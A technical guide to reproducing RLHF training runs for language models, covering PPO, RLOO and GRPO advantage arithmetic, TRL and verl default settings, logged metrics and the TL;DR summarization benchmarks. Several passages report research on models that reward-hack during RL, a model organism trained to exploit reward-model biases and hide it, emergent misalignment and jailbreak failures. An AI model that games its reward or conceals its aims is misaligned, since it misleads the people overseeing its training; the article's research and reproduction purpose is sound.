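# Reproducing reinforcement learning runs for language model alignment, and relying on shared checkpoints

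## What has to be reproduced in an alignment training run

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already predicts text so that its answers fit what people want. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes answers, a scoring function rates them, and a training program changes the model's weights to make highly rated answers more probable. Open-source libraries such as TRL (from Hugging Face), OpenRLHF and verl provide such training programs. Their developers and users also publish example scripts, logged runs and checkpoints (saved weights with the configuration and tokenizer needed to use them).

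Many claims in AI safety research are about how reinforcement learning changes a model, for example that it teaches the model to exploit flaws in the scoring, or that bad behavior learned on one task spreads to others. Outsiders can test these claims only if they can run the training and examine the weights, and for most commercial models they can do neither. Open code and checkpoints make some of these tests possible, provided users know which parts of a run determine its outcome.

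### The three stages

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe the usual pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They rebuilt it to reproduce OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing Reddit posts. The pipeline starts with a base model that has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), this model trains on prompts paired with human-written answers and learns to predict those answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

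The second stage produces a reward model. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer takes a copy of the SFT model, adds an output layer that gives a single number, and trains it on these comparisons with the loss

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt and r the score. If both answers get the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of choice in which σ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers the first option. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, point out that preference data do not determine a unique reward function. For example, adding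 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A logged reward of 3 can therefore be interpreted only in relation to the reward model that produced it.

In the third stage a further copy of the SFT model becomes the policy, the model that reinforcement learning trains. A frozen copy, the reference policy, stays beside it as a fixed point of comparison. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, and each answer with its score and record is a rollout. Training then aims to raise the average of

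R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · KL,

where y is the answer and KL (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. For a single answer, programs estimate it by adding up, over the tokens, the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference policy's. A token to which the policy gives probability 0.5 and the reference policy 0.25 adds 0.69, and with β = 0.05 it costs 0.035 points of reward. According to Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, the answers lose coherence when training pursues the reward model's score without this penalty.

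The classic version of this stage needs up to four models in memory. The policy and a value model (explained below) change during training, while the reference policy and the reward model stay frozen. The reward model is not needed when a simple rule can score the answers, such as a check against the known solution of a mathematics problem. A separate generation engine adds a second copy of the policy, which the trainer has to keep up to date.

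### PPO: ratio, clipping and value model

Several updates may use the same batch of rollouts, so the policy soon differs from the one that wrote them. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games, keeps track of this with a probability ratio ρ: the probability of a token under the current policy, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. At the first update ρ is 1. For each token PPO maximizes

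min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ).

A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better this token turned out than expected, and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose A = 1 and ρ has risen to 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2. PPO uses the smaller of the two, so making the token even more probable does not increase the objective. If A = −1 and ρ is still 1.5, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The unclipped term is now the smaller one, so reducing the token's probability still increases the objective.

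*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that clipping removes the policy's incentive to move beyond the clipping range but does not bound the ratio or the KL. How much clipping matters also depends on the task. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. In language model training, Ahmadian and colleagues saw no meaningful change in the reward curve when they turned clipping off, and clipping had affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. A mistake in the clipping code may therefore leave a language model's reward curve looking normal.

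PPO measures the advantage against the output of a value model, a second trained network that predicts, from the prompt and the tokens so far, how much reward is still to come. In the simplest setting, the advantage at a token is the reward from that point to the end minus this prediction, so a reward of 4.5 and a prediction of 3 give an advantage of 1.5. Most programs also blend in the value model's later predictions, which reduces noise but lets the value model's errors into the signal. A PPO run therefore depends on the value model's initial weights, which Huang and colleagues took from the reward model.

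### The same four scores under RLOO and GRPO

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) does without a value model. For each prompt the policy writes several answers, and the program compares the reward of each with the average reward of the others:

advantage of answer i = R(i) − mean of the other rewards.

Ahmadian and colleagues brought this older estimator to language models. They argue that the reward model scores only complete answers, so it makes more sense to treat the whole answer as one action than to value every token separately. (Whether RLOO also produces better models than PPO is in dispute.)

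If four answers to one prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other three. For the answer with reward 1, that average is (2 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 3.67, so its advantage is −2.67. For the best answer, the average is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2, so its advantage is 4.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, also samples a group of answers and needs no value model. It subtracts the mean of the whole group, here 3, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

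advantage of answer i = ( r(i) − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group.

The deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 14. The population standard deviation is the square root of 14/4, or 1.87, and the sample standard deviation is the square root of 14/3, or 2.16. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std" without specifying which version to use, but the estimate depends on the choice, as *OR Else* (2026) notes.

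| Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage, population | GRPO advantage, sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −1.07 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.39 |

For this one prompt the RLOO and GRPO columns are proportional, so a different learning rate could largely make up for the gap. That no longer works once there is a second prompt whose scores have a different spread. If its four answers score 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.3, the same pattern at a tenth of the spread, RLOO's advantages also shrink to a tenth, with 0.40 for the best answer. GRPO's do not change, and the best answer still gets 1.60. GRPO therefore gives a prompt whose answers receive nearly equal rewards as much weight in the policy update as one with clear differences.

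The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards as a bias towards questions with little variation in their answers, and reports a proposal to leave out the division. But leaving it out also reduces the extra weight given to rare successes on hard questions, which may be what the policy most needs to learn from. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, if one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 with the division (using the population standard deviation) and 0.875 without. If four in eight are correct, each correct answer's advantage is 1 with the division and 0.5 without.

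The KL penalty also enters at different points. TRL's version of RLOO, documented in Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, subtracts the penalty from each reward before computing the advantages. GRPO in its original form instead adds a KL term to the loss and uses a different estimator, so the token that contributed 0.69 above contributes 0.19. The same β, such as 0.05, therefore does not exert the same pull towards the reference policy in both methods. A paper that describes its method only as "reinforcement learning with four samples per prompt" specifies none of these choices.

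### Rerun, reimplementation, replication

The terms for repeating a run are not settled. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which awards badges to papers whose results others have checked, swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, according to its *New Changes to Badging Terminology*. Under the current definitions, in *Artifact Review and Badging*, an independent group reproduces a result if it uses the authors' own artifacts, and replicates it if it uses artifacts it developed independently. Older papers may use the words the other way round, so it is safer to state what was kept the same as in the original run.

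A rerun uses the same code and data again. If it succeeds, it shows that the published materials are complete and produce the reported numbers. It cannot expose a mistake in the code, because it repeats the mistake. A rerun can also cover only part of the work. *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, provides trained weights from which anyone can recompute every reported analysis exactly. The training cannot be repeated exactly, because the seed, the number that starts the random generators, was not fixed. Each condition was also trained only once, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate small differences from chance. Its main finding, a collapse in 100% of cases in every configuration, is large enough that this limitation does not undermine it.

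A reimplementation applies the same method with new code. If it produces the same result, the result does not depend on a quirk of one program, and the written description was good enough to work from. A failure is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in the old code, the new code or a detail that nobody wrote down.

A replication tests the same conclusion with other models or data, and only a replication can help show how general the conclusion is. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning went on to misbehave in unrelated ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a LessWrong post, lists an open replication attempt from 2026 by Sid Black and colleagues at AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. They used the open models Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS with programming problems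 from CodeContests, and found consistent cheating. The post's own result, as its title indicates, was cheating without severe misbehaviour. That makes it doubtful that cheating during training is enough by itself to cause such misbehaviour. It does not refute Anthropic's result, because the models and tasks were different and Anthropic's experiment included fine-tuning on synthetic documents as well as reinforcement learning.

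Sometimes researchers have to reproduce the model they want to study. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a new version of a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. The model and its datasets are public, so researchers elsewhere can try their own auditing methods on it.

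### What a run depends on

Anyone who attempts a rerun has to match, or at least know, nine things.

| Dependency | What identifies it |
|---|---|
| Code | The exact commit of the library and of the training script |
| Software dependencies | Versions of PyTorch, Transformers, GPU libraries and the rest |
| Data | Revision, filtering and order of the prompts, example answers and preference pairs |
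| Starting checkpoints | The exact weights of the SFT model, the reward model and, for PPO, the value model |
| Settings | Every value in force, including defaults that the script never mentions |
| Seed | The numbers behind initialization, data order and sampling |
| Hardware | Type and number of GPUs |
| Generation engine | Program, version, precision and batch size |
| Evaluation | Questions, judge, thresholds and sampling settings |

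The settings cause trouble because most of them don't appear in the training script. The quick-start script in Hugging Face's RLOO documentation specifies only a model, a reward function and a dataset. The library uses defaults for the rest, including the number of answers sampled per prompt. That default is two in version 1.9.0, while *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64.

A model trained on the same data as the original starting checkpoint may not be an adequate substitute for it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on 150 models with a billion parameters each. They gave the same safety training to base models that differed only in seed or also in training data, then recorded how often each failed to refuse on about 3,200 jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in a trick. Two models from the same base model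 failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation dropped to 0.811 when the base models had different seeds but the same data, and to 0.779 when the data differed too. The safety training consisted of SFT and a preference method without reinforcement learning, so the figures may not carry over to PPO or RLOO, but they are reason enough to insist on the exact weights.

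Using the same seed does not guarantee the same model either. Chang and colleagues repeated one base model's training twice on their own GPUs, with identical seed, data and initial weights. After safety training, the new models agreed with the original and with each other barely more than models from different seeds did. GPUs may add numbers in a different order on each run, and rounding then produces tiny differences. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that careful settings can make PyTorch training repeatable on one platform and release, but in general not across GPU types or framework versions. Reinforcement learning gives such differences another way to grow, because one changed token changes the rest of the answer, then its score, and then the policy that writes the next batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore calls for a traceable run, a measured variance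 and a conclusion that does not rest on a single seed, rather than identical bits.

The generation engine can change outputs even when the model always picks the most probable token. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that vLLM, a widely used engine, gives different outputs for the same input when the batch size changes. The paper's evaluations always pick the most probable token, so it fixes the batch size at 128 to keep them consistent.

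Data and evaluation matter most for safety claims, where the effect is often a rate of bad answers. Both have caused problems in research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour elsewhere. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first suggested that a handful of good examples could undo the damage almost at once, but most of that effect came from a difference in response length between the datasets. Once the lengths were matched, the models could go back and forth between misaligned and realigned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that the usual misalignment rates depend on the small set of questions, the choice of judge and the thresholds, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than misalignment. Anyone whose rerun gives a different rate should therefore score the original checkpoint with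 their own evaluation, if that checkpoint is public, before looking for a fault in the training.

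## Reading a library's example scripts and tracked runs

Library documentation contains many training commands, but few come with a result that users can compare with their own run. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation of PPO in TRL, contains one command that only tests whether the trainer starts and another from a benchmark with measured results. The two look similar, and a user who copies the first by mistake won't learn whether their training works.

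### A start-up test and a benchmark

The start-up test runs a script called `ppo.py` for 10,000 episodes, where an episode is one prompt with one answer. The policy and the reward model are both Pythia 1B, a small base model from the research group EleutherAI. Nobody has trained the reward model to score answers, so its scores are arbitrary. If the script finishes, the libraries load, the models fit into memory, and the program can generate, score and update, but the script would also finish if the KL penalty had the wrong sign.

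The benchmark runs `ppo_tldr.py` for a million episodes on TL;DR, the task of summarizing Reddit posts. It starts from an SFT model and a reward model published by Huang and colleagues. Hugging Face links to the resulting checkpoint and a Weights and Biases log. It reports a preference rate of 64.7% for the trained model's summaries and 33.0% for the SFT checkpoint's, with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

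These two percentages probably come from separate comparisons, although they nearly add up to 100. The documentation does not specify what each model's summaries were compared with or how many were used. TRL's earlier RLOO benchmark compared each model's summaries separately with human-written ones, and the SFT checkpoint won about a third of the time there too.

Readers cannot tell from the scripts' descriptions which one has a benchmark. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes `ppo.py` as training a model to write positive or descriptive text, and `ppo_tldr.py` as training it to summarize. A usable reference run has an exact command, named starting checkpoints, the resulting checkpoint, a log, and a score with its evaluation procedure. The TL;DR benchmark has all of these except a full account of the evaluation. The script may also have moved since the benchmark was run. According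 to Hugging Face's *Examples*, basic training scripts no longer count as examples and are now in another folder, so it is best to look for the file in the version of the library that the benchmark used.

### The settings behind the PPO command

The command leaves about half of the important settings to the library's defaults, which Hugging Face lists further down the same page.

| Setting | TRL benchmark | Huang and colleagues |
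|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Learning rate | 3e-6, linear decay | 3e-6, linear decay |
| Batch | 16 × 4 × number of GPUs | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 (default) | 4 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 (default) | 0.05 |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 (default) | 0.7 |
| Longest answer | 53 tokens (default) | 53 tokens |
| Adam epsilon | 1e-8 (default) | 1e-5 |
| Answer without an end token | Score minus 1 | Score set to −1 |

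The batch size is the easiest setting to get wrong because it depends on the number of GPUs. With this command, each GPU processes 16 answers at a time and accumulates the gradients of 4 such passes before updating the weights. On eight GPUs, this gives the paper's batch size of 16 × 4 × 8 = 512 answers. On one GPU, the same command gives a batch size of 64, and the program shows no warning.

With a batch of 512, a million episodes make about 1,950 batches. The trainer goes over each batch four times, so it updates the weights about 7,800 times. With the one-GPU run's batch of 64, there are 15,625 batches and 62,500 updates. *Batch sizes and optimizer steps*, from the documentation of AgileRL, another reinforcement learning library, explains that with the Adam optimizer, how far the weights move depends mainly on the number of steps and much less on the size of each gradient. The one-GPU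 run therefore takes eight times as many steps of roughly the same length, each from a noisier gradient. Raising the accumulation to 32 fixes this, since 16 × 32 × 1 is again 512.

Hugging Face advises users who run out of memory to lower the per-device batch size or raise the number of gradient accumulation steps. Anyone reproducing the benchmark has to do both, for example by going from 16 × 4 to 8 × 8, because changing only one changes the total batch size.

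Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square, plus epsilon, a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 1e-6, the result is 0.99 with an epsilon of 1e-8, TRL's default, and 0.09 with 1e-5, so the weight moves eleven times as far under the default. With a steady gradient of 1e-3, the two settings give almost equal steps. A model with a billion weights and an overall gradient norm of 1 has a typical gradient of about 3e-5 per weight, at which an epsilon of 1e-5 shortens the step by about a quarter. The difference is therefore large enough to matter, although nobody has published a run that isolates it on this task.

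For unfinished answers, both rules in the table use the number 1, but TRL subtracts 1 from the reward model's raw output, while the paper replaces that output with −1. A model ends an answer with a special end token, and Huang and colleagues trained their reward model only on its output at that token. At other positions the output has no defined meaning and is almost always negative, often around −5. If an answer breaks off at the length limit with a raw output of −5, TRL gives it −6 and the paper gives it −1. If the policy finds a way to break off with a raw output of 3, TRL gives it 2 and the paper still gives it −1, so only TRL's rule lets the policy earn a positive reward for an unfinished answer.

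Both differences are based on the documentation, but the code determines what actually runs. The reader should open the script at the commit in question and check whether it overrides any argument after reading the command line. Searching the trainer for `missing_eos_penalty` will then show whether the penalty is subtracted from the score or overwrites it. For epsilon, it is safest to print the optimizer after the program builds it, because a configuration file for distributed training can replace the optimizer settings.

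Reading code printed in documentation is no substitute for reading the library's example scripts and tracked runs. Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), the post that introduced TRL's RLOO trainer, contains a short example that adds the KL term to the reward instead of subtracting it, and leaves out β. A trainer that worked this way would reward the policy for drifting away from the reference policy.

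The command is also newer than the log beside it. The June 2024 launch post already links to the same Weights and Biases run, dd2o3g35. The flag was then called `--non_eos_penalty`, as Hugging Face's *PPOv2 Trainer* shows, and the RLOO documentation of the period describes it as replacing the score with a fixed value. The logged run therefore probably followed the paper's rule, and today's command does not repeat it exactly. The evaluation came after the launch post, since it used GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024.

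### What the logged metrics mean

A tracked run records about twenty curves. The table lists the most informative ones, with values from TRL's documentation and from runs on this task.

| Metric | Healthy | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| `objective/rlhf_reward` | Rises throughout | Flat or falling |
| `objective/kl` | Starts near 0 and grows slowly | Climbs to 50 or more on this task |
| `val/ratio` | Close to 1 | 2 and above, or 0.1 and below |
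| `policy/clipfrac_avg` | A few percent | Tens of percent |
| `val/num_eos_tokens` | Near the number of answers counted | Falls during training |
| `episode` and `lr` | End at 1,000,000 and 0 | The run stopped early |

The main curve, `objective/rlhf_reward`, is the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The log also contains the score and the KL separately, so a reader can recover the KL coefficient β that the run used by subtracting the reward from the score and dividing by the KL. If the score is 3.0, the reward 2.0 and the KL 20, β was 0.05. This quick check catches a changed default or a mislabelled run.

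A rising reward does not guarantee better answers. Two of the 1B runs by Huang and colleagues reached a KL of around 50 and 85 with a higher reward than the others, yet the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. At β = 0.05, the penalty for a KL of 50 subtracts 2.5 points, and the policy had gained more than that by exploiting the reward model. Its summaries ran the words together without spaces. By default, TRL generates sample answers ten times during training and logs them with their scores. A glance at such samples would have exposed this failure, which the reward curve did not show.

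Two curves have "entropy" in their names, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. `policy/entropy_avg` comes from the policy's full distribution during the updates. `objective/entropy` sums the negative log-probabilities of the sampled tokens in each answer and then averages those sums across answers, so it also depends on length. At 0.8 per token, a 30-token answer gives 24 and a 15-token answer gives 12, even though the choices were equally varied. A fall in `objective/entropy` may therefore only mean that the answers got shorter. Entropy has no generally correct value, but a sudden fall towards zero in `policy/entropy_avg` usually means that the policy has settled on a few stock answers.

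`val/ratio` is an average of PPO's probability ratio, so it can be 1 even when the ratios of individual tokens are far from 1, for example when half are 0.5 and half are 1.5. `val/ratio_var` can stay near 0 in this case, because it is the variance of these averages and not of the token ratios. `policy/clipfrac_avg` is a better guide, because clipping applies to each token's ratio. `policy/approxkl_avg` also measures the change from one policy to the next, while `objective/kl` measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy since the start.

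Hugging Face misleadingly describes the policy loss as an indication of how well the policy is performing. The trainer follows Huang and colleagues in shifting the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero. When the probability ratio between the new and old policies is 1, the average loss is therefore also about zero, whether the answers are good or bad. The value loss is more informative because it measures how far the value model's predictions are from the actual rewards.

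The count of end tokens has to be compared with the number of answers it covers. With a batch of 512 on eight GPUs, a healthy value is near 64 if the trainer counts the answers on one GPU and near 512 if it adds up all of them. The user has to check the code to see which it does. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the planned length of the run, so if it starts at 3e-6 and the log ends at 1.2e-6, the run stopped after 60% of that length.

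### Overlaying a new run on the old one

Comparing two runs by eye in separate browser windows is unreliable, because the axes scale differently. openrlbenchmark, an open-source tool, downloads runs from Weights and Biases and draws them in common plots. Hugging Face prints the command that produced the plots of the PPO benchmark, and a user can extend it in three steps:

1. Log the new run to one's own Weights and Biases project and give it a tag.
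2. Keep the existing filter, which selects the project `huggingface/trl` and the tag `pr-1540`, the number of the pull request that the runs belonged to.
3. Add a second filter with one's own account, project and tag, and the same list of metrics.

In this command, the tool groups runs by their output directory and the path of the SFT model. A run that saves its results to another folder, or loads the SFT model from a local copy, will not appear unless the user changes the filter.

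Weights & Biases' *Regression Report* compares TRL runs tagged `calculator` with runs tagged `calculator2`, whose label records a changed minimum answer length and end token. Shared plots show reward, KL, entropy and losses for both sets, so a reader can see whether the change affected only the reward or the whole course of training.

Plots from the PPO command show episodes on the horizontal axis. A run on one GPU with a batch size of 64 and a run with a batch size of 512 both cover a million episodes, so their curves have the same length, although the first run makes eight times as many updates. Their learning rate curves also match. The user has to compare the batch sizes in the configuration because the curves don't show them. Reward curves are comparable only if both runs used the same reward model.

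### The RLOO benchmark of 2024

TRL's documentation for version 0.9.4 describes a benchmark for RLOO on the same summarization task. Hugging Face gives one command for a 1B model and one for a 6.9B model, both with a million episodes and a β of 0.03. Both commands use 256 answers per GPU (16 × 16 and 1 × 256), four times as many as the PPO command. The SFT and reward models again come from Huang and colleagues.

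To evaluate the 1B model, the developers generated 1,000 summaries from each checkpoint and had GPT-3.5 compare each one with a summary written by a person. GPT-3.5 preferred the RLOO model's summary to the human one 532 times, and the SFT model's 344 times. With 1,000 comparisons, each rate has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of posts. The launch post reports much lower rates for the 1B models, with GPT-4 as judge.

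| Trained model | Judge | Trained | SFT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 1B | GPT-4o mini | 64.7% | 33.0% | 31.7 |
| RLOO, 1B | GPT-3.5 | 53.2% | 34.4% | 18.8 |
| RLOO, 1B | GPT-4 | 40.1% | 21.3% | 18.8 |
| RLOO, 6.9B | GPT-4 | 78.7% | not reported | – |

Changing the judge lowered both 1B rates by 13.1 points, so the gap between them stayed the same. The exact match is partly luck, but it shows why anyone repeating the benchmark should score the SFT checkpoint as well as the trained one. A new run that reaches 45% could be a success under GPT-4 but a failure under GPT-3.5. The larger gap for PPO is not evidence that PPO beats RLOO, because the judge, β and the batch size all differ.

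Hugging Face reports 78.7% for the 6.9B model with two answers per prompt, and compares this with the 74.2% that Ahmadian and colleagues reported for the same number of answers. The two runs started from different checkpoints, so the 4.5-point difference does not measure the trainer's quality alone. The documentation for version 0.9.4 lists the 6.9B experiment as still to be done because the jobs had lost access to their machines. It gives a command for this run but no log, so 78.7% is a weaker reference value than the figures for the 1B model.

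According to the launch post, RLOO needs 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and runs twice as fast at 1B parameters and up to three times as fast at 6.9B. Some gain in both is plausible because RLOO has no value model. As a rule of thumb, a model trained with Adam takes about 16 bytes per weight and a frozen one takes 2. PPO, with two trained and two frozen models, then needs 36 bytes per weight, while RLOO, with one trained and two frozen, needs 20, a saving of 44%. The rest of the claimed saving must come from intermediate results, the way the work is split across GPUs, or the settings. A team planning its hardware should measure both trainers with its own answer lengths and batch sizes.

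The post also reports a numerical problem that affects how to read the log. In bf16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits, generation and training produce slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In a small example, the ratios between these probabilities for single tokens ranged from 0.89 to 1.09 before any update, instead of all being 1. TRL's RLOO trainer used PPO's clipped loss and treated the whole answer as one action, so it multiplied the ratios of all tokens. The developers found that clipping removed the learning signal for 20–40% of the data with RLOO, compared with about 3% with PPO.

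The post's example of this contains a mistake. It gives the ratio for one complete answer as 12.19, far outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the sum behind this figure includes ten tokens from generation and only nine from the training pass. With the same nine tokens on both sides, the ratio is about 0.98, and the answer would not be clipped. The mistake does not affect the 20–40% figure, which comes from actual training runs. However, the explanation is less certain than the post suggests, because a similar mismatch in the trainer would produce the same symptom. Anyone using the RLOO log as a reference should therefore check `policy/clipfrac_avg` first. If a new run clips much less, its reward curve may differ even if nothing is wrong with the run.

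### Reference runs in other libraries

Hugging Face's *Paper Index* for TRL now lists settings for dozens of published methods, but gives no scores to aim for. The settings are often described as reproducing the paper's, but some cannot be complete. According to the entry for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, TRL does not support one of the method's five components. The same entry sets the batch per device to 512, which is the paper's total for each update, so on eight GPUs the batch grows to 4,096. According to the entry for *DeepSeekMath*, the paper does not specify its hyperparameters, so the entry uses those of a later model. These include 16 answers per prompt, although *DeepSeekMath* reports 64.

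verl counts its batches differently. According to verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, the training batch size is a total across all GPUs and counts prompts. The number of answers is that figure times the answers per prompt, so a batch of 512 with 4 answers each produces 2,048. Moving a verl run to fewer GPUs leaves the batch unchanged, and moving TRL's PPO command does not. Someone who copies "batch size 512" from one library to the other can easily end up with a different experiment.

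Agreement between the two libraries is also weaker evidence than it looks. According to a note in verl's source code, its developers adapted the function that computes PPO's advantages from TRL's PPO trainer. If that function contained an error, both libraries could have the same error.

The standard first run for prime-rl, a library from the company Prime Intellect, is a start-up test. In Prime Intellect's *Training*, users train a 0.6-billion-parameter model to reverse text on two GPUs, and a clean finish counts as proof that the installation works. This test is comparable to `ppo.py` rather than to the TL;DR benchmark. The library keeps better records than TRL in one respect: every launch saves the command, the configuration file and the full settings after all defaults are applied. A dry run saves the same settings without training, so a user can compare two configurations before paying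 for GPUs.

By default, prime-rl writes its metrics to a local file rather than to Weights and Biases, and it saves no checkpoints. A finished run can therefore have a detailed log but no weights. Prime Intellect recommends watching `mismatch_kl`, which measures the distance between the policy in training and the older copy that generated the answers. A steady rise is an early sign of collapse. A rate of failed rollouts that stays above 5% also deserves attention. TRL's PPO log has no direct equivalent of either metric.

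OpenRLHF distributes launch scripts with its code. The Allen Institute for AI's open-instruct repository contains the training code for the institute's Tülu models, whose weights are public. For both, users have to check for each run whether a log and an evaluation belong to a given script. If a public checkpoint comes without its log, users can still compare final scores, but they cannot tell when a new run began to diverge from the original.

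### What a tracked run cannot establish

A log records what the program reported under the settings it was given. It may identify the commit, but if a developer edits the trainer without committing the change, the logged configuration stays the same. Weights and Biases can save such edits as a patch if the script runs from a code repository, but the patch won't include changes to a copy of PyTorch or Transformers elsewhere on the machine.

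Readers also can't tell from a published log how many other runs the developer discarded. Huang and colleagues' two over-optimized runs are public because the team chose to train with four seeds and report the failures. TRL's PPO documentation links to a single run. If half of all runs failed in this way, a developer who tried three seeds would have at least one good curve to publish seven times out of eight. A newcomer whose only run failed could then look for a bug that doesn't exist.

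The connection between a run's log and its checkpoint is usually the least well documented. Hugging Face's *ppo_tldr*, the model card of an earlier TRL checkpoint for this benchmark, records eight devices, a total batch of 512, seed 42 and an epsilon of 1e-8. These values are enough to work out the batch arithmetic and confirm that the run used the default epsilon. But the card lists the training data as an "unknown dataset" and omits the TRL commit that produced the weights. The 1B PPO checkpoint from the original paper, cleanrl's *EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__ppo__tldr*, has no model card.

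It is also unclear whether the linked run, dd2o3g35, used PPO or RLOO. The launch post for RLOO presents it as an example, while the PPO documentation lists it as the PPO benchmark. The sample answers printed in the PPO and RLOO documentation are identical, including every decimal of their scores. The reader can settle this by checking the log for `loss/value_avg`, which only a trainer with a value model, such as the PPO trainer, produces.

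To test whether a checkpoint comes from a logged run, a user can also generate a few hundred answers from the checkpoint with the original temperature and length limit, score them with the published reward model, and compute their KL from the SFT model. The average score and KL should be close to the last values in the log. If the log ends at a KL of 20 and the checkpoint gives 8, the weights come from another run or an earlier step. If the values match, the checkpoint probably comes from the logged run, although a slightly different version of the code could have produced the same averages.

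## Reproducing a known result: the TL;DR summarization runs

The TL;DR benchmark in TRL grew out of two reproductions of OpenAI's early RLHF work, both led by Shengyi Huang. In 2023, Huang and colleagues rewrote OpenAI's 2019 training code and described the work in a post, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They could run the old and new code side by side and compare the numbers. In 2024, Huang and a larger group rebuilt the summarization experiment that OpenAI had published in 2020. OpenAI had released the code for running the finished models but not the code for training them, so the group had to reconstruct the training from the paper, the data and the released code.

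### What remained of OpenAI's 2019 experiment

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on four tasks. Two were summarization, and the other two were continuing a book excerpt in a positive or a physically descriptive style. People chose the best of four continuations, and about 5,000 such choices were enough for the style tasks.

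OpenAI's public code, *lm-human-preferences*, trains reward models and policies, but OpenAI tested it only with the smallest GPT-2 model (124M parameters). The released human labels compare texts from the 774M model. Outsiders have therefore never been able to rerun the main experiments exactly, even in 2019.

By 2023 even the small version was hard to run. Some of OpenAI's text data was corrupted or missing, so Huang and colleagues substituted similar datasets from Hugging Face, without knowing whether this changed the results. The program needs TensorFlow 1, which does not work on A100 GPUs. It also cannot accumulate gradients, so the full batch has to fit in memory at once. The only machine they found that could run it had eight 32 GB V100s and rented from Amazon for $31.21 an hour. The Hugging Face account vwxyzjn still hosts a copy of the labels, sorted by task, in the dataset *lm-human-preferences*.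 Its readme is only 21 bytes long, so users have to work out the format from OpenAI's code.

### Matching the learning curves

Two programs that sample their own answers soon produce different data, and then it is difficult to tell a bug from chance. Huang and colleagues avoided this with a method that works for any reimplementation:

1. Run the original program and log its metrics.
2. Save the prompts, answers and rewards from its first batch.
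3. Feed these to the new program, and compare the metrics after two passes over the data.
4. When they agree, let both programs train in full and overlay the curves.

The third step exposed a difference between the Adam optimizers in TensorFlow and PyTorch. The last column of the table covers a PyTorch optimizer that Huang and colleagues wrote to follow TensorFlow's formula.

| After two passes | TensorFlow Adam | PyTorch Adam | PyTorch, TensorFlow formula |
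|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the old policy | 0.00037 | 0.0024 | 0.00037 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

PyTorch and TensorFlow add Adam's constant epsilon at different points. Adam's running averages start at zero and are much too small at first. PyTorch corrects the average of the squared gradient before adding epsilon, while TensorFlow adds epsilon to the uncorrected value. In the first steps, epsilon is therefore large relative to that uncorrected value, which makes TensorFlow's updates smaller.

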